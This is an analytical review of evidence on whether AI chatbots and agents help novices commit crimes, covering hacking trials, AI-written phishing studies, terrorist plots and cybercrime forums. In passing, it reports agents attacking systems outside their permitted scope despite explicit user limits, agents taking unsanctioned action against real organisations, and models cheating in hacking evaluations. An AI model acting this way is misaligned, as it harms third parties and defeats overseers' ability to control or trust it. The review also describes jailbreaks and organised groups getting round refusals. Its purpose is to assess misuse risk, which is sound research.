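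The model had improved, but the user's job had also changed. In the biology studies, novices using a chatbot often did much worse than the chatbot did alone, partly because they had to ask the right questions and notice mistakes. An agent reads the error message itself and tries again, so the novice's poor questions and typing mistakes no longer limit it. The person only has to choose a goal, start the agent and restart it if it gets stuck.

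This removes much of the need for tacit knowledge in hacking. An experienced hacker has a feel for which oddities are worth pursuing, and a beginner would need years to learn it from written advice. If the agent has a similar feel, the beginner doesn't need to learn it. Most novices in biology can't yet rely on an agent in this way, because it would need a laboratory robot to handle a pipette.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. They inferred this from running the agent themselves, without recruiting novices or including a comparison group. The earlier trial partly makes up for the missing comparison, because it found that people almost never solved the harder challenges without AI. If novices with an agent solved even half of those challenges, the uplift would be very large. Ten novices with an agent and ten without would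 probably be enough to confirm an effect that large, so the trial would be cheap.

A real novice would face some obstacles that the researchers did not. Installing the software puts some people off, although a chatbot can talk them through it. The AI company might refuse the request or close the account. The user also has to pick a victim, profit from the break-in and avoid arrest, and a capture-the-flag challenge includes none of those steps.

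The more serious limitation is that nobody was defending the systems. A competent security team may notice an intrusion and shut it down, and it may have AI as well. RAND's researchers accept this and argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Until such tests exist, the result applies best to neglected systems with known flaws, which are common.

The time and cost figures may also be slightly too low, because not every run started from scratch. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about partly repaired systems, which later attackers could exploit more cheaply.

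### Longer attacks on simulated networks

AISI's tests support the view that agents improved quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, ranks hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, then estimates the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that was a task that would take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and they succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limit properly.

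AISI also tests models on two simulated company networks, where an attack takes many linked steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network, which takes 32 steps, in six of ten attempts. It completed the attack on the other, which no model had done before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack three times in ten. These networks had no defenders either, and the agent started with access to the network, so the test didn't measure whether it could break in.

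Some caution about agents' scores is reasonable, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut in a test hasn't necessarily shown that it could attack a real network. However, AISI also capped how much computing each model could use on the timed tasks, which it says understates what the models can do. It is hard to say whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

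The institute's later evaluations in 2026 have mostly tested models rather than people, so the RAND trial remains its main evidence about human novices. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by about four to seven months, so by December 2026 people can probably download models that hack about as well as the ones RAND used in April.

### What the person still contributes

If an agent can hack alone, a skilled user may have little advantage over an unskilled one. The best evidence comes from penetration testing, in which an organisation pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience of this work and gave one person in each pair, chosen at random, access to an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to test the same simulated network.

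Thirteen of the 20 people with an agent (65%) got into the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without one (15%), a risk ratio of 4.3. If the agent made no difference, a gap this wide would occur only about three times in 1,000. The agents cost roughly $7 per person to run. But the highest individual score went to someone working without AI, so the best human testers could still compete.

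These participants weren't novices, and all 40 at least broke into the outer network. To see what the human contributed, Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person in either group, but did not reach the internal network. They take this as a sign that getting deeper into the network is still difficult without people. A single run is weak evidence for that, because even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance as the assisted participants, it would fail about one run in three.

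The records of what people did are more informative. When one participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant asked it to explore more widely, and it got in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A novice could have been just as persistent as the first participant. Other contributions required expertise. For example, someone noticed from experience that an attempt was taking too long, which led the agent to find and fix the fault.

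A novice would also find it hard to tell whether the agent had succeeded. Experts rejected about a quarter of the findings that the assisted participants reported, often because the evidence didn't support them. One report described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had shown that a takeover was possible.

Controlling the agents was a bigger problem. Fifteen of the 20 people with an agent attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without one. The group with agents made 505 such attempts and the other group made eight, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Agents sometimes attacked these systems after their users had explicitly told them where to stop.

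Criminals have no authorised scope to stay within, but they might still want an AI agent to act only against its intended target. Extra activity could attract attention, or damage a hospital when the target was a shop. Specialists also have trouble keeping agents on target. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Unskilled people who supervise agents may therefore cause harm that they did not plan or understand.

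Data from a hacking competition suggest that AI doesn't close the gap between beginners and experts. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a great deal, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams chose whether to use an agent, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the company has a commercial interest. But the result is plausible. When a task is beyond the agent, someone has to notice that it is stuck and suggest another approach, and experts are better at that. When the agent can finish the task alone, as in RAND's retest, the user's skill matters much less. AI may therefore give beginners little help with a given kind of attack until agents can carry it out alone, and much more after that.

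### AI-written scam emails

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. Both need much less technical skill than hacking. Researchers have measured how well AI does at phishing by sending people harmless imitations and counting the clicks.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an early experiment in which emails written by GPT-4 did better than generic ones but much worse than emails people had designed using rules about how deception works. That gap had apparently closed when Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 101 volunteers for *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes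 the largest of the three experiments, which sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training.

| Experiment | Clicks on generic emails | Clicks on AI-written emails | Clicks on expert or hand-tailored emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

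The two 2026 papers disagree about whether AI matches people. The equal scores in the smaller experiment are not strong evidence of equal skill, because with about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. Its volunteers had also told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made it easier to find information about them. In the larger study, Czybik and colleagues started with only an email address and used models that ran on their own computers, which they describe as a conservative test. AI probably does better against people than that study's 10.0% against 24.2% implies, at least with stronger models, but the study gives a more realistic idea of how often people click.

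Czybik and colleagues also separated the effect of having AI write the email from the effect of tailoring it to the recipient, which the smaller experiment had mixed together. Generic emails written by AI did no better than generic emails written by people, so the benefit came from personalisation.

AI's main advantage is that it personalises emails cheaply, at about $0.03 each in the large study. At that price, 1,000 emails cost $30 and bring about 100 clicks. Someone writing by hand would need about 410 emails to get as many clicks, which would take nearly 70 hours at ten minutes each. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That figure comes from an economic model, and a click doesn't always lead to a theft, but it is hard to dispute that automation makes these campaigns more profitable.

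### The test on older people

Older people lose a great deal of money to online fraud, so they might be more vulnerable to AI-written emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, with each person receiving between one and three. Twelve people (11%) clicked, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 18%.

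The test had no group that received emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. A scam email copied from an old campaign might also have fooled 12 people. The volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about emails and received several within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this made them more careful than usual, in which case the real rate would be higher.

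The differences between chatbots deserve even less weight. Meta's models produced eight of the 12 successful emails, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew no clicks. But the test used only nine different emails from five chatbots (Reuters account in Carrier Management, 2025), so a chatbot's result could easily depend on whether one email happened to offer something appealing.

### Would an unskilled sender do as well?

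These experiments compare messages that researchers produced and sent, so none of them measures uplift to an unskilled sender. The researchers also had systems that a novice with an ordinary chatbot lacks. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that finds information about a target, writes the email and tracks the result. Czybik and colleagues linked several models together to do much the same.

The large study allows a rough guess. Its generic human-written emails came from real scam campaigns, so they resemble what a novice might find and copy. Since generic AI emails did no better, a novice who just asks a chatbot for a scam email probably gains few extra clicks. One who writes badly in the target's language would gain more, because a chatbot fixes the mistakes that give many scams away. A novice who could build a working system to personalise emails might raise the click rate from around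 4% to around 10%. Doing so took the researchers programming skill, but AI agents now write programs, so that obstacle is probably shrinking too.

A direct test would not be very difficult. Researchers could ask novices to write harmless messages, half of them with a chatbot and half with web search only, and send them to people who had agreed to take part. Detecting a rise from 3.9% to 10% would require about 270 recipients per group by the standard approximation. The real number would be higher, because emails from the same sender tend to perform similarly.

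Frauds that last for weeks take more than one convincing email. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for AISI on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They graded 20,088 answers from 1 to 6 on whether a fraudster could use the answer directly and, separately, on whether it offered more than a web search would. On the first measure, 88.5% of answers were refusals or gave only generic information.

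The second measure is less reassuring, because nearly a third of answers improved on basic search results, if only by organising the information better. The other 67.5% were refusals or no better than search. Experts judged what a search would have found without running any searches, a weakness Mai and colleagues acknowledge. They also used an AI model to grade the answers, and tried only simple ways of getting round refusals.

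About 5.6% of answers contained something ready to use. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* attributes these almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards, but its figures suggest the sources were more mixed. The two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed gave ready-to-use answers 22.5% of the time, but they supplied only a small share of all answers, so they account for about a quarter of the ready-to-use ones. The rest came from models that still had at least some safeguards.

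Models gave about the same help whether the supposed fraudster was a lone amateur or part of an organised group. Amateurs may still benefit less, because an experienced fraudster may know better what to do with an answer, and the study had no human participants to test this. It also covered only text, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images, voices or video, and there AI gives a novice a finished product instead of advice. The uplift from these tools could be considerably larger, since few people could fake a relative's voice with only a search engine.

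## What is known about offenders who used chatbots?

Court files, police statements and interviews differ from uplift trials and covert tests because they concern people who meant to do harm, some of whom did. These sources leave little doubt that attackers have used chatbots to prepare for violence, including bombings. But in the best-documented cases, the attacker asked for information that a search engine could probably have supplied, or had other help that probably mattered more. In online crime, people who already had skills seem to have gained more from AI than newcomers did, at least until mid-2026.

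### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected cases from Europe and North America. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots whose planners used chatbots. It focuses on operational use, meaning help with preparing an attack, and excludes propaganda, which the researchers say many extremists already use AI to make or spread.

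The article also counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, which by late October 2026 was about one known plot every two months across two continents. Eleven is a minimum for that period, so the two numbers need not conflict.

ICCT selected plots in which somebody used a chatbot, so its cases can help explain how plotters use chatbots, but not whether those who do succeed more often. Testing that would require comparing these cases with similar plots that didn't involve chatbots. Even then, the two groups of plotters might differ in age, ideology or competence.

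In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe what plotters used AI for, based on their database of plots and attacks from that year. Some used it to learn about subjects ranging from avoiding detection to making explosives. Some had it create images of the attack they were planning. Others refined their tactics in conversation with it, getting advice tailored to their situation.

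A search engine can find much of the same information, and a picture of an attack probably doesn't make anyone better at carrying it out. A chatbot differs most from a search engine in giving personal advice, but a plotter who thinks the advice is good may still have a poor plan.

Broekaert and Webber report a notable rise in such cases during 2025. Some rise was likely even if chatbots had no effect on terrorism, because more people were using chatbots in general. If there were 50 plots a year and the share of plotters who used chatbots grew from 10% to 40%, the number of cases involving AI would rise from 5 to 20 with no increase in plots. Investigators have probably also become more likely to look for chat records.

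Early reports of a case may contain little information. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning, but released few details. The allegation alone doesn't establish whether the AI gave major help, such as choosing a weapon, or minor help, such as correcting the spelling in a manifesto.

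Extremists also share advice with one another on getting past refusals, according to ICCT.

### What individual attackers asked

On 1 January 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the explosives in the truck went off. Six days later, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* (2025), police said he had used ChatGPT to look into how much explosive he would need, where to buy materials, and how to get a phone without identifying himself. The sheriff called this a "game changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device.

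OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. This does not contradict the police account of what the soldier did, because OpenAI was claiming that he could have found the same information by searching online.

OpenAI is probably mostly right on that narrower point, since people use search engines every day to find shops and compare phones. Uplift is more plausible for working out an amount, because a chatbot can do the calculation for the user, though it can also get it wrong. The soldier was also hardly a novice, since Special Forces training presumably taught him more about weapons than most people learn. When the sheriff spoke, officials had not yet established what set off the explosion. They knew what the soldier had asked, but could not know what he would have done without the answers.

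The Palm Springs bombing is a better test of whether a chatbot can replace human help. On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in California. The explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the building. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025), records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions.

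Prosecutors alleged that the bomber also had a partner, a 32-year-old man they charged with sending him large quantities of explosive material. The man arrived at the bomber's home three days after the recorded AI research and stayed for two weeks, during which the two ran experiments in a garage. They had met in online forums for people who believe that nobody should be born (OPB, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, 2025). These were allegations in a criminal complaint, not court findings.

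If they are right, the second man provided materials and physical help, which a chatbot cannot provide. The experiments would have given the bomber some of the practical knowledge that Kenney thought people could not learn from manuals. Practice can also expose plotters, but OPB reports that relatives knew about the experiments and raised no concerns with the authorities.

The chats took place almost four months before the attack, so reading about explosives apparently did not take up most of that time. The bomber could probably have done that reading without AI, since the US Department of Justice had already found many bomb-making instructions in 1997. Investigators could not conclusively establish what was in the explosive mixture, so it is hard to tell whether he followed the chatbot's advice at all.

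Other attacks, such as stabbings, need so little technical knowledge that a chatbot can add little. In Finland, a 16-year-old used a chatbot for months to work on a manifesto and a plan before a school stabbing in May 2025, according to Security Management. If the chatbot mattered, it may have done so in ways that uplift trials don't measure, by keeping the teenager occupied with the plan or by making a vague idea feel like a serious project.

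An older British case raises the same possibility. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested a man with a crossbow at Windsor Castle. He planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth and had discussed the plan with a chatbot that played his girlfriend. He did not need a chatbot to explain how to use a crossbow, but he may have wanted approval for his plan.

A deadlier case, outside ICCT's two regions, was the November 2025 explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi, which killed several people. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks how terrorists use the internet, found that a group aligned with Al Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). As in the Las Vegas case, this doesn't show that the attackers had no other way to get the information.

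In some crimes "involving ChatGPT", the chatbot did not help the offender commit the crime. In 2025 a drunk 20-year-old student in Missouri damaged 17 parked vehicles. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT about ten minutes after leaving the scene. He admitted what he had done and asked how likely the police were to catch him. The chatbot told him the offence was serious, but also advised him on avoiding attention.

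The chatbot could not have helped him damage the cars, because he had already done so. It might have helped him escape punishment, but the police found a detailed confession in the conversation after he gave them his phone and password. He pleaded guilty to a felony and received five years of probation and 200 hours of community service. Counts of offenders who consulted chatbots could include both him and the Palm Springs bomber, so they are of little use unless they separate chatbot use in preparing a crime from use afterwards.

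### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge. She interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the results of 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people.

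They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek at every stage of an operation. Before attacks, members asked about captured equipment, faulty weapons and explosives. During attacks they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they used AI to review what had gone wrong. Both main factions had specialist units that questioned the chatbots and passed the answers to commanders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access.

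Foreign jihadists taught selected commanders to use the tools. Members of one faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for roughly 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers provided laptops, helped set up accounts, and gave further help when a chatbot refused to answer. If a company blocked an account, trained users moved to another.

The terrorist groups in the study got past refusals, but they had trainers, paid subscriptions, several accounts and people to call when they got stuck. The interviews therefore only partly support ICCT's view that the study demonstrates "how easily" such groups can bypass safeguards. A teenager acting alone has none of those resources. An organisation, however, needs only a few people who can bypass safeguards, because everyone else can pass their questions to them.

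It is harder to say whether the answers made the group more dangerous. Former members said its bombs had become more powerful and it had learned to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out.

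The chatbots' effect is hard to separate from the trainers' because they arrived together. Juelich thinks jihadist groups share knowledge of AI through the same routes they have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If a camp's bombs improved after foreign operatives visited, the operatives may have been the reason. A former member could sincerely credit the chatbot for something the group would have learned from its visitors anyway.

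The interviewees are also an unusual sample. ADF Magazine, which covers security in Africa, describes them as mid-level commanders and specialists who were last involved in 2024. People in those positions were more likely than most members to see AI in use, so their experience may not reflect the organisation as a whole. Their accounts of training in 2025 may be partly second-hand. Former members may also exaggerate to seem important, or attribute their own advice to a machine.

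There are still reasons to take these accounts seriously. Members of two rival factions described similar arrangements, which makes it less likely that they made the story up together. They also mostly knew older models, so their accounts may understate what current models could do, although current safeguards may be harder to get past.

The study is good evidence that at least one experienced armed group routinely uses chatbots. That contradicts the earlier view that jihadists are slow to adopt AI and use it mostly for propaganda. The study is weak evidence about novices, because the main users were commanders and specialists in an organisation that had been fighting for years. Juelich calls the technology an "operational assistant", which fits a group that already knows how to fight and wants to do it better. It also fits the view of analysts and American officials consulted by the New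 York Times, as quoted by ASIS, that AI is unlikely to transform terrorism overnight.

### Newcomers and experienced criminals online

Online crime leaves many more traces than terrorism because criminals discuss their methods, sell tools and complain on forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms related to AI. They found 97,895 relevant discussions begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely, then examined a smaller sample from a collection that ran to July 2026.

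Newcomers appeared to gain little. For a while, sellers advertised "dark AI" products as chatbots without safeguards, made for crime. Many forum users asked for free access and speculated about how the products would change hacking, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of newcomers using them to learn cybercrime skills or make working tools. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Advertisements for such tools are therefore poor evidence of what buyers can do with them.

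People who could already program reported more success. They used ordinary chatbots to find errors and write routine code, often for legal jobs or hobbies. Several warned that users who don't understand the code well enough can't tell which part has broken or ask for the right fix. Novices in the biology studies had much the same problem.

Another reason beginners gained so little is that they could already find much of what they needed by searching. A person who wants to commit a simple online crime doesn't have to write a program. Forums already offer finished scripts, templates and services, some of them free, and these have often worked for other people. A beginner who uses a chatbot to write a worse version of an existing tool gains nothing over copying that tool. Newcomers also come to the forums for company and reputation, which a chatbot can't give them.

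Hughes and colleagues used a language model to sort the 97,895 discussions, and it labelled only 106 as being about somebody overcoming a barrier with AI. That count is not a reliable measure of how rare uplift is, because the researchers checked the specific labels and found that they were almost always wrong. They therefore based their conclusions on their own reading of the discussions.

AI had a bigger effect on businesses that already depended on volume. Forum users filled websites with machine-written text to earn advertising money, ran fake social media accounts and sold hastily made e-books. Some used generated pictures and cloned voices in romance scams. Others sold fake nude images of real women, which seriously harm the victims and require no skill from the customer. Most of the schemes still took a lot of manual work, and many brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

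AI also reduced the income of some of the same people. Spam websites lost visitors when Google began to answer questions with AI summaries. Romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, and that others had become suspicious of anyone they met online. A new tool can make each scammer more productive without raising profits, because everyone else has the tool too.

From late 2024, forum users found it increasingly hard to get working jailbreaks, and those they found usually lasted a few days to a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which they found slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have made large-scale misuse by newcomers harder. They had not expected such a favourable conclusion, and their paper is otherwise critical of the AI industry.

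From January 2026, many forum users took up Claude for programming, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. A common story was of someone finishing a program with AI but failing to make money from it. This part of the study rests on only 575 discussions and covers just the first months after agents became able to complete RAND's practice attacks almost unaided. Beginners may be slow to discover what the agents can do, or practice attacks may be a poor guide to profitable crime. It isn't yet clear from the forum evidence which explanation is right.

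The study also relies heavily on what people did not post. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving beginners real new abilities, someone would be selling guides, and sellers would be boasting about it. That is persuasive for forums where people advertise everything else, but less so for beginners who succeed and keep quiet, or for organised gangs, which the study doesn't cover. Police and security firms report that fraudsters use cloned voices and faked video against companies and consumers, but forum users mostly discussed news stories about this kind of fraud. The researchers infer that more professional operations carry it out. If so, the forums understate how much AI is changing fraud, but the people who gain are still mostly established criminals.

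### Which offenders come to light

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect, and unlike forum posts, these reports can show what offenders typed into the chatbot. But each company sees only its own users, and it usually doesn't learn whether the offender used the answer or whether the crime succeeded.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the reports because companies generally don't release the data behind them. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major new threat. AI companies have more mixed incentives, because reporting misuse is embarrassing but also lets them advertise their monitoring and the power of their products.

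The most prominent cases in such reports are not about novices. Hughes and colleagues discuss one from Anthropic, in which cyber-espionage groups used a coding assistant to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale, not to invent new methods. A critic of the report pointed to a high failure rate. The case matches the pattern on the forums, where AI mostly helps people do more of what they could already do.

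Police records are biased in a different way. An offender who plans with a chatbot may leave a complete, dated account of the plan on a phone or a company's servers. That makes the offender easier to catch and convict, as it did in Missouri and in the Florida case that OpenAI referred to the FBI. Known offenders may therefore include too many chatbot users. If u is the share of all offenders who use chatbots, c₁ the chance that police catch a user, and c₀ the chance that they catch a non-user, then:

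share of chatbot users among caught offenders = u × c₁ / [u × c₁ + (1 − u) × c₀]

Chatbot users could be overrepresented or underrepresented among the offenders police catch. If 30% of offenders used chatbots, and police caught 60% of those users but only 40% of other offenders, chatbot users would make up 39% of those caught. If chatbots instead helped people escape, and the two catch rates were reversed, the share would be 22%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, though the known cases suggest that careless users are the easiest to find. A careful offender who asked a few innocent-looking technical questions, or deleted the chat history, might appear in the files as someone who never used a chatbot.

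Combining the sources would help somewhat. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold different information. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share it. Such a centre could follow a case from the first suspicious question to the arrest or the attack, which no company or police force can easily do alone.

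Even a complete case file would not show what the offender would have done without the chatbot. The Palm Springs bomber might have found the same information in an hour of searching, or he might have given up. Investigators could partly test this by giving the questions from an offender's chat log to novices who have only a search engine. If most of the novices found equally good answers within a day, the chatbot probably added little information. If almost none did, that would be the first solid sign of uplift in a real case. The test would be cheap, and police already have the logs. It would not measure any effect the chatbot had on the offender's persistence or confidence, which may have mattered more than information in cases like the Finnish stabbing.

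## Would uplift seen in a study mean more crime?

An uplift trial measures how often volunteers succeed at a task they have agreed to attempt. The amount of crime also depends on how many people want to commit it, how many give up, how many the police catch in time, and how much damage the rest do. Chatbots could change all of these. If planning with a chatbot led to enough arrests, crime could fall while volunteers' success rates in trials rose.

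### From intention to damage

A simple formula joins the parts:

expected harm per year = N × k × (1 − s) × p × d

The expected damage from a crime is N × k × (1 − s) × p × d. N is the number of people who start planning the crime, k is the share who persist until they make an attempt, and s is the share of attempts that the police or anyone else stops. p is the chance that each remaining attempt succeeds, and d is the average damage from a success. Uplift trials estimate how chatbots change p, usually for only part of the crime. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply attempts, success rate and damage in much the same way. They define AI's contribution as the difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it.

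Most serious crimes take several steps, and the chance of success depends on getting through all of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled this for biological attacks. They assumed that a few actors have far more skill and resources than everyone else, and that skill and resources raise an actor's chance of completing each step. In their model, a successful attack most likely comes from a highly capable actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

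Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices each have a 20% chance of completing any one step of a crime, and ten experts each have an 80% chance. If the crime takes five steps, we would expect 0.3 successes among the novices and 3.3 among the experts. If it takes two, we would expect 40 and about six.

The hardest step in a task does most to limit who succeeds, so a tool that removes it can matter more than one that makes several easy steps easier. In RAND's retest of its hacking challenges, an AI agent carried out nearly all the steps, whereas chatbots in biology have mostly explained steps that the novice still has to perform.

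### A worked example

Suppose ten people attempt a crime each year, and each has a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year, or about one every two years. These inputs and the others in the table are invented, except for the two uplift figures, which are the best estimate (1.42) and upper limit (2.62) for a typical task in Active Site's laboratory trial. Nobody knows whether those two figures apply to any real crime.

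| Situation | Attempts | Share stopped | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbots | 10 | 0% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Uplift of 1.42 | 10 | 0% | 7.1% | 0.71 |
| Uplift of 2.62 | 10 | 0% | 13.1% | 1.31 |
| Uplift of 1.42, with chat monitoring | 10 | 30% | 7.1% | 0.50 |
| More people persist, no uplift | 14.2 | 0% | 5% | 0.71 |
| More people persist, uplift of 1.42 | 14.2 | 0% | 7.1% | 1.01 |

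Monitoring would have to stop about 30% of attempts to cancel an uplift of 1.42, and about 62% to cancel an uplift of 2.62. Companies' referrals to the police presumably stop some attempts, but nobody has published what share. No company can monitor people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

In the last two rows, the chatbot also keeps some people from giving up. Suppose the original ten attempts came from 20 people, half of whom gave up. If encouragement and quick answers kept 71% of the 20 trying instead of 50%, there would be 14.2 attempts. That would add as many successes as the 1.42 uplift, without making anybody more skilled. If the chatbot had both effects, the number of successes would double.

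Most uplift trials would miss this effect because their volunteers have already committed to the task. The nearest evidence is the onboarding uplift in RAND's hacking trial. The table probably overstates the effect a little, since people who would have given up without a chatbot may be less able than those who would have carried on.

### An estimate for biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a similar chain from past cases, expert interviews and forecasts. It covers only the risk that an individual or a group of up to five starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti asked what would happen if a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if AI also helped people write satisfactory attack plans. Six subject experts and five superforecasters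 then gave their own estimates.

| | Without this help | With this help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic each year (Righetti) | 0.15% (range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year (Righetti) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic each year (reviewers) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year (reviewers) | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The expected deaths are averages over many possible years, and in nearly all of them nobody would die this way. The estimates also assume that nobody adds new safeguards. The top of each range for the chance of an epidemic is at least 70 times the bottom, so the estimates are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for prediction.

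One such assumption is what share of capable people would try, which a laboratory trial can't measure. In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make such a virus and avoid being stopped rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks non-biologists are less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of capable science graduates who try in a given year, from about three to about six in 100 million, with a similar doubling among less qualified people. Without that doubling, the same rounded inputs give a risk a little more than half as high.

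The result of Active Site's trial was far below the 10-point rise, and even the upper end of its confidence interval was only about 6 points in the chatbots' favour. But a real offender could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and would now have better models.

### How much of the risk is new?

One side of the dispute argues that only risk beyond that of existing tools should count, and that the evidence for such risk is thin. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply this test to open-weight models, comparing them with closed models and older technology such as web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, hacking and scams, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess the added risk.

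*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for assessing the risk a model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without the model, identifies the defences that already exist, presents evidence of what the model adds, considers how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. People can read the same study and disagree because they judge some of these steps differently. For example, someone who thinks a bank can easily block an AI-written scam may accept that the scam is more convincing and still expect little extra fraud.

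The principle of comparing models with existing tools is hard to object to but difficult to apply. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. A comparison at release also can't settle how much harm an open-weight model will do, because users can retrain it later and weaken its safeguards.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four studies of language models and biological attacks and argued that the evidence of uplift was thin. In one study, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but no group used search alone. The RAND and OpenAI trials did have such a group and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for others to judge it. Peppin and colleagues concluded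 that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with having only the internet. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models, so they had some commercial interest in the answer, though they also called for more rigorous tests.

That conclusion was stronger than four small or poorly documented studies could support. It is also out of date for biological knowledge, where novices have since shown large gains.

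Peppin and colleagues' other argument has held up better. They pointed out that information is only one part of an attack, and said they knew of no study connecting better information to success at the later stages. Active Site's trial has since tested part of that connection and found no significant improvement.

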